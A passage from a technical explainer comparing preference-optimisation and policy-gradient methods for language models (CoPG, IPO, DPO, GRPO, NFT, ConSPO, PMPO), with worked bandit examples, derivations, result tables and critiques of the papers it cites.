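The constant β log Z also explains the choice of baseline. Averaging the CoPG gradient when both outputs come from μ gives

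2 E_μ[ (regularised return of y − its average over μ) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the off-policy update with the average-return baseline from the first section. At the optimum every return equals β log Z, which is 0.41 in the example, but the developer doesn't know this number in advance. The average return in the data is a running estimate of it, like the intercept in an ordinary regression. If the developer fixes the baseline at another value c, training pushes each log-ratio toward (r − c)/β. Those targets correspond to "probabilities" that don't sum to one, so the policy can't match them all, and where it ends up depends on how often each output occurs in the data.

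Any weighted average of the regularised returns equals β log Z at the optimum, so using the average over the policy's own outputs as the baseline would also leave π* unchanged. Flet-Berliac and colleagues' claim that the baseline must be the average over the data is therefore slightly too strong. Averaging over the data does, however, require no new samples, and it makes the update the gradient of a loss with a single optimum.

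### The bandit experiment

A bandit is a problem with a fixed set of actions, or arms, each of which gives an immediate reward. Flet-Berliac and colleagues used a bandit with three arms, rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5. They sampled 10,000 pairs of arms, drawing one member of each pair from a distribution that picks the worst arm 70% of the time and the other from a distribution that picks it 90% of the time. Then they trained with CoPG, with IPO on Bradley–Terry labels, and with a policy gradient that treated the stored pairs as if the current policy had sampled them. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible J and the policy's J.

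CoPG's regret fell to zero. IPO and the policy gradient with a value baseline both converged to the wrong policy, and the policy gradient without a baseline made the starting policy worse. The problem is simple enough to calculate where each method stops:

| Method | Final probabilities of the three arms | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.29 |
| CoPG | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0 |
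| Policy gradient, value baseline | 0.81, 0.17, 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IPO | 0.42, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 0.19, 0.25, 0.56 | 0.64 |

Without a baseline, all the rewards are positive, so the policy gradient becomes reward-weighted likelihood on data in which four out of five samples are the worst arm. The value baseline, which was the policy's average reward without the KL term, equals 2.32 at π*, while every regularised return is 2.13, so the update still pushes each arm down in proportion to its frequency in the data. The remaining error is small, and including the KL term in the baseline would remove it. IPO's error has a different cause. It optimises win rates instead of rewards, and with the same β it stays closer to the reference policy.

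### A missing comparison

All three arms occur in the bandit data, as the theorem requires. To see what happens when an output is missing, take the three-output example with β = 0.5 and a dataset that contains only the pair A, B. The margin of A over B is θ₂ and its target is 1/β = 2, so the loss is proportional to (θ₂ − 2)². The parameter θ₁ doesn't appear in the loss, so gradient training from zero never changes it and ends at θ = (0, 2).

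| Pairs in the data | Final θ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A, B | (0, 2) | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.96 |
| A, B and A, C | (4, 2) | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Training on A and B makes A 15 times as likely as B, exactly the ratio under π*. But A has lost four-fifths of its probability, and nearly all the probability has gone to C, which never appeared in the data and has a reward of zero. The regularised objective J has fallen from 0.20 to −0.08; its maximum is 0.41.

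As with InfoNCA on the same pair, raising θ₂ favours C even more than A. Every policy with θ₂ = 2 has zero loss, and among these policies A's probability can be anything between 0 and 0.94. The starting point and the shared parameters determine which of them training reaches. IPO with unanimous labels stops earlier, at θ₂ = 1, where A has a probability of 0.09. Under DPO, θ₂ keeps growing and C's probability approaches 1.

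Adding the pair A, C supplies the second equation, θ₁ − θ₂ = 2, and training recovers π*. As with DPO, the pair B, C isn't needed, so the theorem's support condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. On-policy sampling corrects the problem without planning by the developer. At θ = (0, 2), 96% of fresh samples are C, and the policy gradient on J is (0.08, −0.08), which lowers C and raises A.

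### Summaries and dialogue

To test CoPG on real text, Flet-Berliac and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries and human preferences between pairs of summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the summaries to obtain π_ref. They also trained a reward model on the preferences, which matched the human preference on 72.8% of held-out pairs, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained with CoPG on these scores, and with DPO and IPO on the same pairs, relabelled so that the higher-scoring summary was preferred.

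The researchers trained each method for two passes over the data with each of six values of β. The best values were 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. The researchers then retrained each method with its best value and scored new summaries of 1,024 validation posts every 100 steps. CoPG reached the highest reward and got there fastest, IPO came second, and DPO came last. On a second dataset, of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, CoPG also achieved higher rewards at a lower KL divergence from the reference model than IPO or DPO.

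CoPG had more information than the other two methods in this comparison, because it used how much better one summary was and they used only which was better. The comparison shows that reducing a known reward to labels loses useful information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the squared loss. The same reward model supplied the training target and scored the summaries, so the results measure how well each method optimised that score, not how good people would find the summaries. Llama-2-7B is an old model, and the experiments include no policy gradient on fresh samples.

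The researchers were surprised that DPO came last, because they expected labels from a reward model to follow the Bradley–Terry model. They suggest that DPO would need several rankings of each pair. That would help only if the labels were random, so that the higher-scoring summary sometimes lost. If the higher-scoring summary always wins, every ranking of a pair is the same, and DPO's optimum stays at an infinite margin.

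When β was too low, CoPG became unstable and the reward of its summaries dropped, but the problem didn't show up in the loss on validation pairs. As the example with A and B shows, a policy can fit its pairs well and still produce poor outputs, because the loss doesn't cover the outputs that have gained probability. The only direct way to check for this is to sample from the model during training.

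### Stored pairs against fresh pairs

IPO can train on either stored or fresh outputs, so it can be used to test directly how much the source of the data matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same IPO loss both ways on four datasets of summaries and conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the original pairs in place of human judges, and the offline policies trained directly on these pairs. The online policies trained on fresh samples labelled by a smaller preference model, which had been trained on the same pairs. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

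At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent than offline training did, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. This is surprising because both methods learned from the same set of judgments. Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations.

In the most informative test, which concerned coverage, they trained a new policy offline on every pair that the online run had generated. With the pairs in their original order, this reproduced the online run almost exactly, because the updates were identical. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on every dataset but one, although the outputs were exactly the same. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. So the right outputs have to appear while the policy is likely to produce them, not just somewhere in the data.

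Training on better outputs didn't help either. When both outputs in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. It worked much better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model. This fits the coverage example, since pairs of excellent outputs contain no comparison with the mediocre ones the starting model produces.

Tang and colleagues think the poor result with excellent outputs conflicts with theory, which they take to predict that offline IPO improves on the policy that generated the data. They suggest that the theory fails because real datasets lack full support. That is probably part of the explanation, but the theory's guarantee is also weaker than they say. The IPO optimum is a compromise between a high win rate over the data and closeness to π_ref, so it can be worse than the policy that generated the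 data if that policy is far from π_ref.

Offline policies identified the preferred output in a stored pair with 60–70% accuracy, while online policies stayed at about 50% or below. Yet the online policies generated better answers. The policy at θ = (0, 2) is an extreme case of this mismatch between ranking and generation, because it ranks A and B correctly but almost always produces C.

The result also depended on the kind of loss. With plain likelihood training on the better of two outputs, online training still beat offline training on most of the datasets, but training on the shuffled online data did about as well as the online run. This is probably because likelihood training directly raises the probability of the outputs it trains on, whereas a contrastive loss can widen the margin between two outputs while both lose probability to other outputs.

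The gap between online and offline training remained in models with up to 11 billion parameters, but the gap for shuffled online data shrank with model size on two of the three datasets tested. These were T5 models, an older design, so the experiments are evidence that the order of the data can matter, but they don't show how large the effect is in current models.

### How sampling changes the optimum

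Even with unlimited labels and full coverage, the distribution of the pairs can change what a method learns. CoPG has the same optimum under any full-support distribution because its targets are consistent. If X should lead Y by 1 and Y should lead Z by 2, then X should lead Z by 3, so one policy can satisfy all three targets. IPO's targets usually conflict. In the bandit problem, they are 0.24 for the best arm over the second, 0.46 for the second over the third, and 0.64 for the best over the third, although the first two add up to about 0.7. The policy has to compromise, and the most frequent pairs have the most influence.

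Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a different group from the one behind InfoNCA, analysed this compromise. If both outputs in each pair come from μ, the IPO optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the chance that y beats a random output from μ. IPO therefore maximises a regularised reward, but the reward is a win rate against the dataset. The DPO optimum has no such formula. Chen and colleagues prove that it is independent of μ if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which human preferences rarely do.

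Their condition for the DPO optimum is that each output's predicted win rate against the data equals its true win rate. The predicted rate rises with the output's log-ratio, so DPO and IPO always put the log-ratios in the same order given the same μ, although the sizes of the gaps differ.

People wouldn't always want that order. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 99% of the time. X wins every head-to-head comparison, but on evenly sampled pairs its average win rate is 51% and Y's is 66%, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. Both methods therefore favour Y. X comes first only if Z makes up less than about 2% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for every set of preferences, but that for any set with such a winner, some distribution puts that winner first.

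If preferences grow stronger with distance in the ranking, as they do under Bradley–Terry, IPO ranks the outputs correctly for every μ, and sampling affects how far apart they end up. In the bandit problem, the two better arms beat the worst one 82% and 73% of the time, a difference of 9 points. Against the best arm, they win 50% and 38% of the time, a difference of 12 points. The gap between good outputs is larger when they are compared with good opponents, so data from a stronger policy give a more concentrated result. Chen and colleagues prove this for preferences with a few good outputs and a long tail of bad ones.

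The effect can build up when developers train in rounds and each new policy generates the next set of pairs. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, the policy may never settle. With β = 0.1, a fixed uniform reference model and only fresh samples, IPO oscillates once each output beats the next more than about 67% of the time. If preferences have a clear order and the latest policy replaces the reference model after every round, all the probability eventually moves to the top output, as it also does with regularised reward maximisation. In the three-output example, a second round that starts from π* raises A's probability from 0.65 to 0.93. Mixing in older data and keeping a fixed reference model both make the process more stable.

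Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, using four answers per prompt. Oscillation grew stronger and the policies became more concentrated as the settings relied more on the latest policy. They calculated each round from the formula instead of training a language model, so the experiment shows that realistic preferences can produce these effects but not how often they occur in practice.

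As with DPO, CoPG's result depends on μ if the policy can't fit every target. In the three-output example with θ₂ frozen at zero, A's final probability is 0.41 when the pairs come from π_ref and 0.36 when all three pairs are equally common. The first value matches the policy gradient's result under the same restriction, but only because the restriction keeps A twice as likely as B.

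## Group-relative policy optimisation: a policy gradient read as a contrast between good and bad samples

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the policy-gradient method that DeepSeek used to train its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Developers use it mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The older method PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt with each other, so it doesn't need a critic.

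For each prompt, the policy generates K answers and a checker gives answer i a reward r_i. GRPO then centres and scales the rewards within the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of answer i receives the advantage A_i. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

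Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. With each update, the policy can move further from π_old, the policy that produced the answers. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio ρ = π(token)/π_old(token) and clips the result. A token in a correct answer stops contributing once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and a token in a wrong answer stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Many versions also include a KL penalty.

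On the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, nothing is clipped, and the gradient of ρ is ∇log π. The derivations below are for this first update, leave out the KL penalty, and treat a whole answer as one action.

### The policy gradient as an average over pairs

Write g for ∇log π(y), and draw two outputs y and y′ independently from the current policy. Multiplying out gives

E[ (r − r′)(g − g′) ] = E[r g] + E[r′ g′] − E[r g′] − E[r′ g]

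The first two terms are both the policy gradient. In the third, r and g′ come from independent outputs, so the average is E[r]·E[g′], which is zero because E[∇log π] is zero on-policy. The fourth term vanishes for the same reason, so

∇E_π[r] = ½ E[ (r − r′)(g − g′) ]

In the three-output example, half the CoPG update on fresh pairs recovers the policy gradient from the first section:

0.02·(0, 1) + 0.14·(1, −1) = (0.14, −0.12)

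The proof uses no preference model or reference model and holds for any numerical rewards, so every on-policy policy gradient is a contrast between pairs in this sense.

The same algebra works inside a group. Centring the rewards on the group mean is equivalent to comparing every answer with every other:

(1/K) Σ_i (r_i − mean(r)) g_i = (1/2K²) Σ_i Σ_j (r_i − r_j)(g_i − g_j)

Of the K² terms in the double sum, K compare an answer with itself and are zero. The average is therefore (K − 1)/K times the policy gradient. RLOO removes this factor by leaving each answer out of its own baseline, but the learning rate can absorb it anyway.

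If the answers come from another distribution, the formula instead gives the off-policy update with the average reward as its baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) studies group-relative methods in this setting and recommends regularising the policy updates and actively shaping the data distribution.

### Correct and wrong answers in one group

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update has a simple form. Let a group of K answers contain m correct and n wrong ones. The mean reward is m/K and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K, so the advantages are

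correct: (n/K) / (√(mn)/K) = √(n/m)

wrong: −(m/K) / (√(mn)/K) = −√(m/n)

Let ḡ₊ be the average gradient of the correct answers and ḡ₋ that of the wrong ones. The group's update is

(1/K) [ m √(n/m) ḡ₊ − n √(m/n) ḡ₋ ] = (√(mn)/K) (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

For m = 2 and n = 6, the coefficient is √12/8 ≈ 0.43. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for binary rewards without clipping. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) divides the same update evenly among all mn pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so each pair has a weight of 1/(K√(mn)), or about 0.036 when two of eight answers are correct.

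If GRPO only centred the rewards and didn't divide by the standard deviation, the coefficient would be mn/K², the square of the one above:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages, correct and wrong | Coefficient with scaling | Coefficient without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

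Scaling thus gives relatively more influence to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. If p is the success rate on a prompt, the plain policy gradient is ∇p. In the limit of very large groups, GRPO's update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% therefore increases GRPO's objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A policy that solves every prompt is the best one under either objective, but when prompts compete for the same parameters, the best policy can differ between them.

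GRPO's original loss also divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length, because it averages over tokens. With a fixed baseline b, the average update is then the policy gradient for a reward of (r − b)/length. This reward is highest for short correct answers, and among wrong answers it is higher for longer ones.

### Two answers or sixteen

If GRPO is a contrast between correct and wrong answers, one of each should be enough to train on. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind dynamic fine-tuning, tested this idea in *It Takes Two*. They argue that a group mainly serves to supply contrasting samples, and that GRPO is "secretly" doing DPO. The usual view was that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the baseline accurately.

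When GRPO samples two answers and one is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1, and the update is ½(g₊ − g₋). This is the pairwise identity with r − r′ = 1. Pairs with two correct or two wrong answers have no effect. Across a range of models and tasks, two-answer GRPO retained 98.1% of the performance of 16-answer GRPO while using 12.5% of the generated answers and 21% of the training time.

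That is a large saving for a small loss, but a ratio of final scores understates the loss, because part of both scores was there before training. If a model improved from 40% to 50% with 16 answers, 98.1% of its final score would be about 49%, so the smaller group would have achieved only about 90% of the improvement.

Wu and colleagues hold that group size affects only how noisily GRPO estimates its contrastive gradient. This is true if the rewards are centred but not scaled. With scaling, group size also changes the average update. On a single prompt with binary rewards, the average always points along the policy gradient, since it is a coefficient times the expected gap between correct and wrong gradients. But the coefficient depends on both the success rate and K:

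| Success rate on the prompt | Average coefficient, 2 answers | 16 answers | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The two-answer column is exactly p(1 − p), so two-answer GRPO follows the plain policy gradient on average. In the example, it gives (0.14, −0.12), while a very large group gives (0.35, −0.30). The coefficient for a prompt with a 50% success rate is about five times that for a prompt with a 5% success rate when the group has two answers, and about three times when it has 16. The experiment therefore compared two slightly different objectives as well as two levels of noise.

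The explanation that Wu and colleagues offer for the low noise is less convincing than the result. They prove that subtracting a wrong answer's gradient from a correct one's reduces variance if the two gradients are positively correlated, and they expect such a correlation because the same model produced both answers from the same prompt. But once the prompt is fixed, the answers are independent samples and their gradients are uncorrelated. Correlation could still come from differences between prompts. Even there, E[g] = 0 forces the expected gradients of correct and wrong answers to point in opposite directions on every prompt, which hardly suggests a positive correlation. (Dividing by length breaks this last step, so it may not hold for GRPO as implemented.)

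In the three-output example, pairing samples makes the policy-gradient estimate noisier. With 16 samples, its total variance is 0.0145 if we split them into eight pairs, 0.0085 with no baseline, and 0.0065 if we compare all 16 with each other. Larger groups give a less noisy estimate from the same number of samples. Real training averages over many prompts at every step, which may be why the extra noise did little harm in the two-answer runs.

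Other experiments also suggest that group size matters. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Nemotron-4B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight. At every group size, the gradients of the answers in a group varied along only about two effective directions, which fits a contrast between two averages. The model still learned faster with larger groups, and the paper attributes this to a better estimate of the gap between those averages. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the training objective fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight, but the larger groups took more compute per step.

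Small groups work poorly on hard prompts. At a success rate of 10%, a pair of answers contains one correct and one wrong answer only 18% of the time, whereas a group of 16 contains both kinds 81% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairs for prompts with a success rate of 30–70% and larger groups for hard ones. A fixed group size wastes samples on both hard and easy questions. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that even with eight answers, a hard question may yield no correct one, while an easy question receives more samples than it needs.

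### The same pair in different groups

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, concludes that GRPO is provably different from DPO, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. The proof uses four answers, a, b, c and d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only a and b, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.2 and the advantages are 1 and −1, a gap of 2.0. In a group of all four, the standard deviation is larger, and the gap between a and b shrinks to about 0.91 (0.89 if the standard deviation is rounded to 0.45). GRPO therefore separates a and b less than half as strongly, although their rewards are unchanged.

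This example changes both the size of the group and its members, but changing the members alone is enough to change the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer. With binary rewards and a group of eight, the gap is 2 if four answers are correct, 2.3 if two are, and 3.0 if only one is.

Both claims can be true because they concern different parts of the update. Wu and colleagues describe the direction that each pair contributes, g₊ − g₋, which GRPO and DPO share. Gaikwad's example concerns how much weight the pair receives. In DPO the weight is βσ(−βm), which shrinks as the pair's own margin m grows. In GRPO the weight depends on the rewards of the whole group, so the initial weight on a fresh group is the same however well the policy already separates the two answers. GRPO slows down instead because the policy produces fewer wrong answers and more groups are all correct.

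The weights determine the direction of the sum. The policy gradient in the example puts 0.02 on the pair A, B and 0.14 on the pair A, C. If we swap the two weights, the update becomes (0.02, 0.12). Every pair still favours the correct output, but a small step in this direction lowers A's probability. Truong and colleagues infer from the shared direction that DPO is a less computationally demanding alternative to GRPO for agents, systems that solve a task over many steps with tools. The shared direction alone doesn't support this. Like GRPO, their method generates several attempts with the current policy before training on the best and the worst, so it keeps one of GRPO's main computational demands. It does gain fresh data, which DPO normally lacks.

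Gaikwad also describes the dependence on the group as more than a rescaling of the gradient. Within a single group it only rescales the gradient, because all the advantages share one standard deviation. Across prompts it changes the direction of the total update, as the coefficients above show. With more than two levels of reward, it can also change the average direction for a single prompt, because the standard deviation then depends on which answers happen to be in the group.

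The counter-case comes from a wider project to determine which preference methods are equivalent. Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, starts from a score for each output and allows three operations on the difference between two scores: adding a penalty that is itself a difference of scores, multiplying by a weight that depends only on the prompt, and applying an increasing or decreasing function. If a method fits this pattern, Opal reduces it to a standard form, and two methods with the same form count as equivalent. Of 33 methods, 25 fit the pattern and reduce to 14 forms, and ten of these methods share a form with DPO.

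Requiring either a standard form or a concrete counterexample is a good idea, but Opal's definition of "equivalent" is weak. Gaikwad calls methods equivalent if they give the same preference order and the same best decisions, and acknowledges that such methods can have different gradients and end at different parameters. This is the ranking sense of equivalence from the first section. It doesn't imply a shared optimal policy, although Gaikwad says that equivalent methods have one.

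The classification isn't fully consistent with the definition either. An increasing function preserves order, so DPO and IPO, which use the same log-ratios with different loss functions, should count as equivalent. The table puts them in separate classes because the standard form also includes the loss function. It puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class, although Gaikwad describes SimPO as scoring an output by its log-probability divided by its length, and ORPO as scoring it by its odds.

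The counterexample doesn't extend to RLOO either, although Gaikwad also lists it as group-dependent. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so for a fixed group size K, the gap between two advantages is always K/(K − 1) times the gap in reward, whatever the other answers are. GRPO treats the same pair differently in different groups because it divides by the standard deviation, not because it uses a group.

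### Wrong answers as likelihood data

Negative-aware fine-tuning starts from supervised learning and arrives at GRPO's update. *NFT* (2025) makes use of the wrong answers by treating the policy that generated the data as a mixture:

π_old(y) = p π₊(y) + (1 − p) π₋(y)

Here p is the success rate, π₊ is the distribution of its correct answers, and π₋ that of its wrong answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the policy π to imitate π₊. But if π stands in for π₊, the mixture formula also implies a distribution for the wrong answers:

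π₋(y) = ( π_old(y) − p π(y) ) / (1 − p)

The developer can therefore fit both kinds of answer by maximum likelihood, the correct ones under π and the wrong ones under this implied distribution. With ρ = π(y)/π_old(y) for the whole answer, differentiation gives these weights on ∇log π(y):

correct: 1

wrong: −pρ / (1 − pρ)

When the answers come from the current policy, ρ = 1 and the second weight is −p/(1 − p). If two of eight answers are correct, p = 0.25 and the weights are 1 and −1/3. GRPO's weights were 1.73 and −0.58, in the same three-to-one ratio. The likelihood update for the group is (m/K)(ḡ₊ − ḡ₋), and multiplying the prompt's loss by √(n/m) gives exactly GRPO's update.

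This agreement holds only for the update at one policy, and after the first step the methods treat a wrong answer differently. If the answer's probability has halved, its likelihood weight shrinks from −0.33 to −0.14, and the weight approaches zero as the probability does. GRPO instead cuts off a token's contribution when its ratio crosses the clipping limit. The gradual shrinking also avoids the danger of negative weights discussed earlier. The likelihood term for a wrong answer reaches a finite maximum when π(y) = 0, so driving log π(y) towards minus infinity cannot lower the loss without limit.

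With unlimited samples from π_old and a sufficiently flexible model, π = π₊ maximises both likelihood terms. That is also the target of one round of expectation maximisation with binary rewards. The wrong answers therefore don't change the optimum, but they provide extra information about it when samples are few. *NFT* reports substantially better results than supervised methods without negative feedback, and performance comparable to GRPO in online training on mathematics. This suggests that much of the practical gap between likelihood training and reinforcement learning came from ignoring the wrong answers, though it doesn't show that the two remain the same once the data are off-policy.

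### Making the contrast depend on the policy

GRPO already contrasts correct and wrong answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proposes a different contrastive loss, ConSPO, to address what it sees as two weaknesses in GRPO. GRPO gives all the correct answers in a group one weight and all the wrong answers another, even if some wrong answers are far more likely than others. It also compares answers by clipped ratios to the old policy, although the policy's actual probabilities determine what it generates.

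ConSPO gives each answer a score s, its average log-probability per token. It then compares each correct answer i with all the wrong answers j in the group, using a temperature τ:

P_i = exp(s_i/τ) / ( exp(s_i/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) )

Training maximises the average of τ log P_i. The weight on a correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − P_i. The wrong answers together get a negative weight of the same size, most of which falls on those with the highest scores. This is the same kind of loss as InfoNCA, except that a correct answer gets the whole reward share and the scores don't use a reference model. With one correct and one wrong answer, it has the same form as the DPO loss.

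Suppose a group has one correct and two wrong answers, and τ = 0.1:

| Answer | Average log-probability per token | GRPO weight | ConSPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.6 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −0.24 | −0.005 |

ConSPO concentrates on the wrong answer that is more likely than the correct one. If the correct answer's score later rises to −0.3, its ConSPO weight drops to 0.12. To keep the weights from shrinking too early, ConSPO subtracts a margin from each correct answer's score. The margin starts at zero and increases during training.

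GRPO's equal weights may not be a defect. On-policy sampling already makes likely wrong answers appear more often, and with equal weights the average update on a prompt follows the policy gradient. ConSPO counts an answer's probability a second time, so it loses this property. The complaint about likelihood also holds only if correct answers should be individually more likely than wrong ones, which high expected reward doesn't require. For example, a policy could spread 90% of its probability evenly over 100 correct answers of equal length and give the remaining 10% to a single wrong one. Each correct answer would then be less likely than the wrong one, with a probability of 0.9%, even though the policy would usually be right.

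The reported scores still favour ConSPO. These are averages over seven mathematics tests for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by standard deviation and length | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 40.0 |
| SAPO, the best of the competing methods | 42.8 |
| ConSPO | 44.4 |

ConSPO beat GRPO on all seven tests, by 3.2 to 6.1 points, and the paper reports gains with other models and training data. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced ConSPO, and the method changes the score, the weighting and the margin at once, so the result isn't clean evidence for the contrastive weighting in particular. Dr. GRPO is closer than GRPO to the plain policy gradient but did slightly worse on the tests, so on this evidence, closeness to the policy gradient doesn't explain why a method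 did well.

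## PMPO: adding bad outputs to a likelihood method

Unlike GRPO, reward-weighted likelihood has no negative weights, so it makes no use of failed outputs. In *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* (2024; published in 2025 as *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*), Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues found a way to use those outputs within the likelihood framework. They call the method PMPO because it adapts maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), their 2018 method based on expectation maximisation, to preference data.

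### Replacing success with the absence of failure

Here p is the reference model's success rate, r(y) is the probability that output y succeeds, and π₊ and π₋ are the distributions of the reference model's successful and failed outputs. One round of expectation maximisation trains the policy to imitate π₊, so it maximises

E_π₊[ log π(y) ] = (1/p) E_π_ref[ r(y) log π(y) ]

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace r(y) with 1 − f(y), where f(y) is the probability of failure:

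E_π₊[ log π(y) ] = (1/p) E_π_ref[ log π(y) ] − (1/p) E_π_ref[ f(y) log π(y) ]

The first average on the right equals −KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant. The second is 1 − p times the average log-probability of the failures. So

E_π₊[ log π(y) ] = −((1 − p)/p) E_π₋[ log π(y) ] − (1/p) KL(π_ref‖π) + constant

Imitating the successes is therefore the same as lowering the likelihood of the failures while staying close to the reference model, because removing the failures from the reference distribution leaves only the successes. The KL term and its direction, with the average taken over the reference model's outputs, both follow from the algebra. In DPO and regularised reward maximisation, the KL penalty is instead part of the objective from the start.

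### One coefficient for every prompt

Dividing the right-hand side by (1 − p)/p gives a simpler objective for the failures:

−E_π₋[ log π(y) ] − (1/(1 − p)) KL(π_ref‖π)

The KL coefficient is the reciprocal of the failure rate, so it differs between prompts. If the reference model usually fails, the coefficient is close to 1, so training can remove most of the distribution. If the model rarely fails, the coefficient is large and protects the many good outputs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note this but replace the coefficient with a constant β for simplicity.

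For a fixed reference model, a fully flexible policy and outputs that always succeed or always fail, we can calculate what the replacement does. This is the result with β = 2:

| Reference model's failure rate | Derived coefficient | Policy's failure rate after training with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 80% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 10% | 10 | Approaches 0%, but the loss has no minimum |

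If β is larger than the derived value, the trained model still produces some of the failures. If β is smaller, the penalty on failures outweighs the KL term, and the loss can decrease without bound.

The division also multiplies each prompt's weight in the total loss by p/(1 − p), though it doesn't change the optimum for any single prompt. A prompt with a 90% success rate then counts nine times as much as before, and one with a 10% success rate counts a ninth as much. This matters when prompts share parameters and an update that helps one hurts another.

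Neither simplification had much effect in most of the PMPO experiments. The researchers sampled four outputs at a time and labelled the better two as good and the other two as bad, which fixed the failure rate at one half. The derived coefficient is then 2 on every prompt, the value they used when training on bad outputs alone. If a program checks the answers instead, the failure rate varies between prompts, so a single β fits only some of them.

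### Why the penalty needs an anchor

Without the KL term, the constant negative weights leave the loss with no lower bound. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second problem, which is that the plain penalty lowers the probability of some outputs but doesn't determine which others should gain it.

Suppose that in the three-output example the developer knows only that B is bad. B makes up 10% of the reference model's outputs, so the derived coefficient is 10. Training with gradient steps leads to these policies:

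| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

With no anchor, A disappears along with B, and all the probability goes to C, which, like B, has a reward of zero. At β = 10 the policy loses B and keeps the original 2:7 ratio between A and C. This is the best possible result from the label, since the developer never said that C was bad. At β = 5 the anchor is too weak to protect A, because A and C share a parameter and lowering B's probability favours C.

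The KL term has no effect on the first step because its gradient is zero when the two policies are equal. The first update is therefore (−0.7, 1.6) for every β in the table, which lowers A as well as B, and the KL term has to restore A in later steps.

KL(π_ref‖π) goes to infinity if the policy stops producing something that the reference model produces, so it can counter a penalty that also goes to infinity. KL(π‖π_ref) stays finite when the policy drops an output, so no coefficient would make it strong enough.

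How a developer estimates the KL term also matters. Suppose n of K sampled outputs are bad, and the developer uses the same K samples for the penalty and for KL(π_ref‖π), with the derived coefficient K/n. The part that depends on the policy is

−(1/n) Σ_bad log π(y) + (K/n)·(1/K) Σ_all log π(y) = (1/n) Σ_good log π(y)

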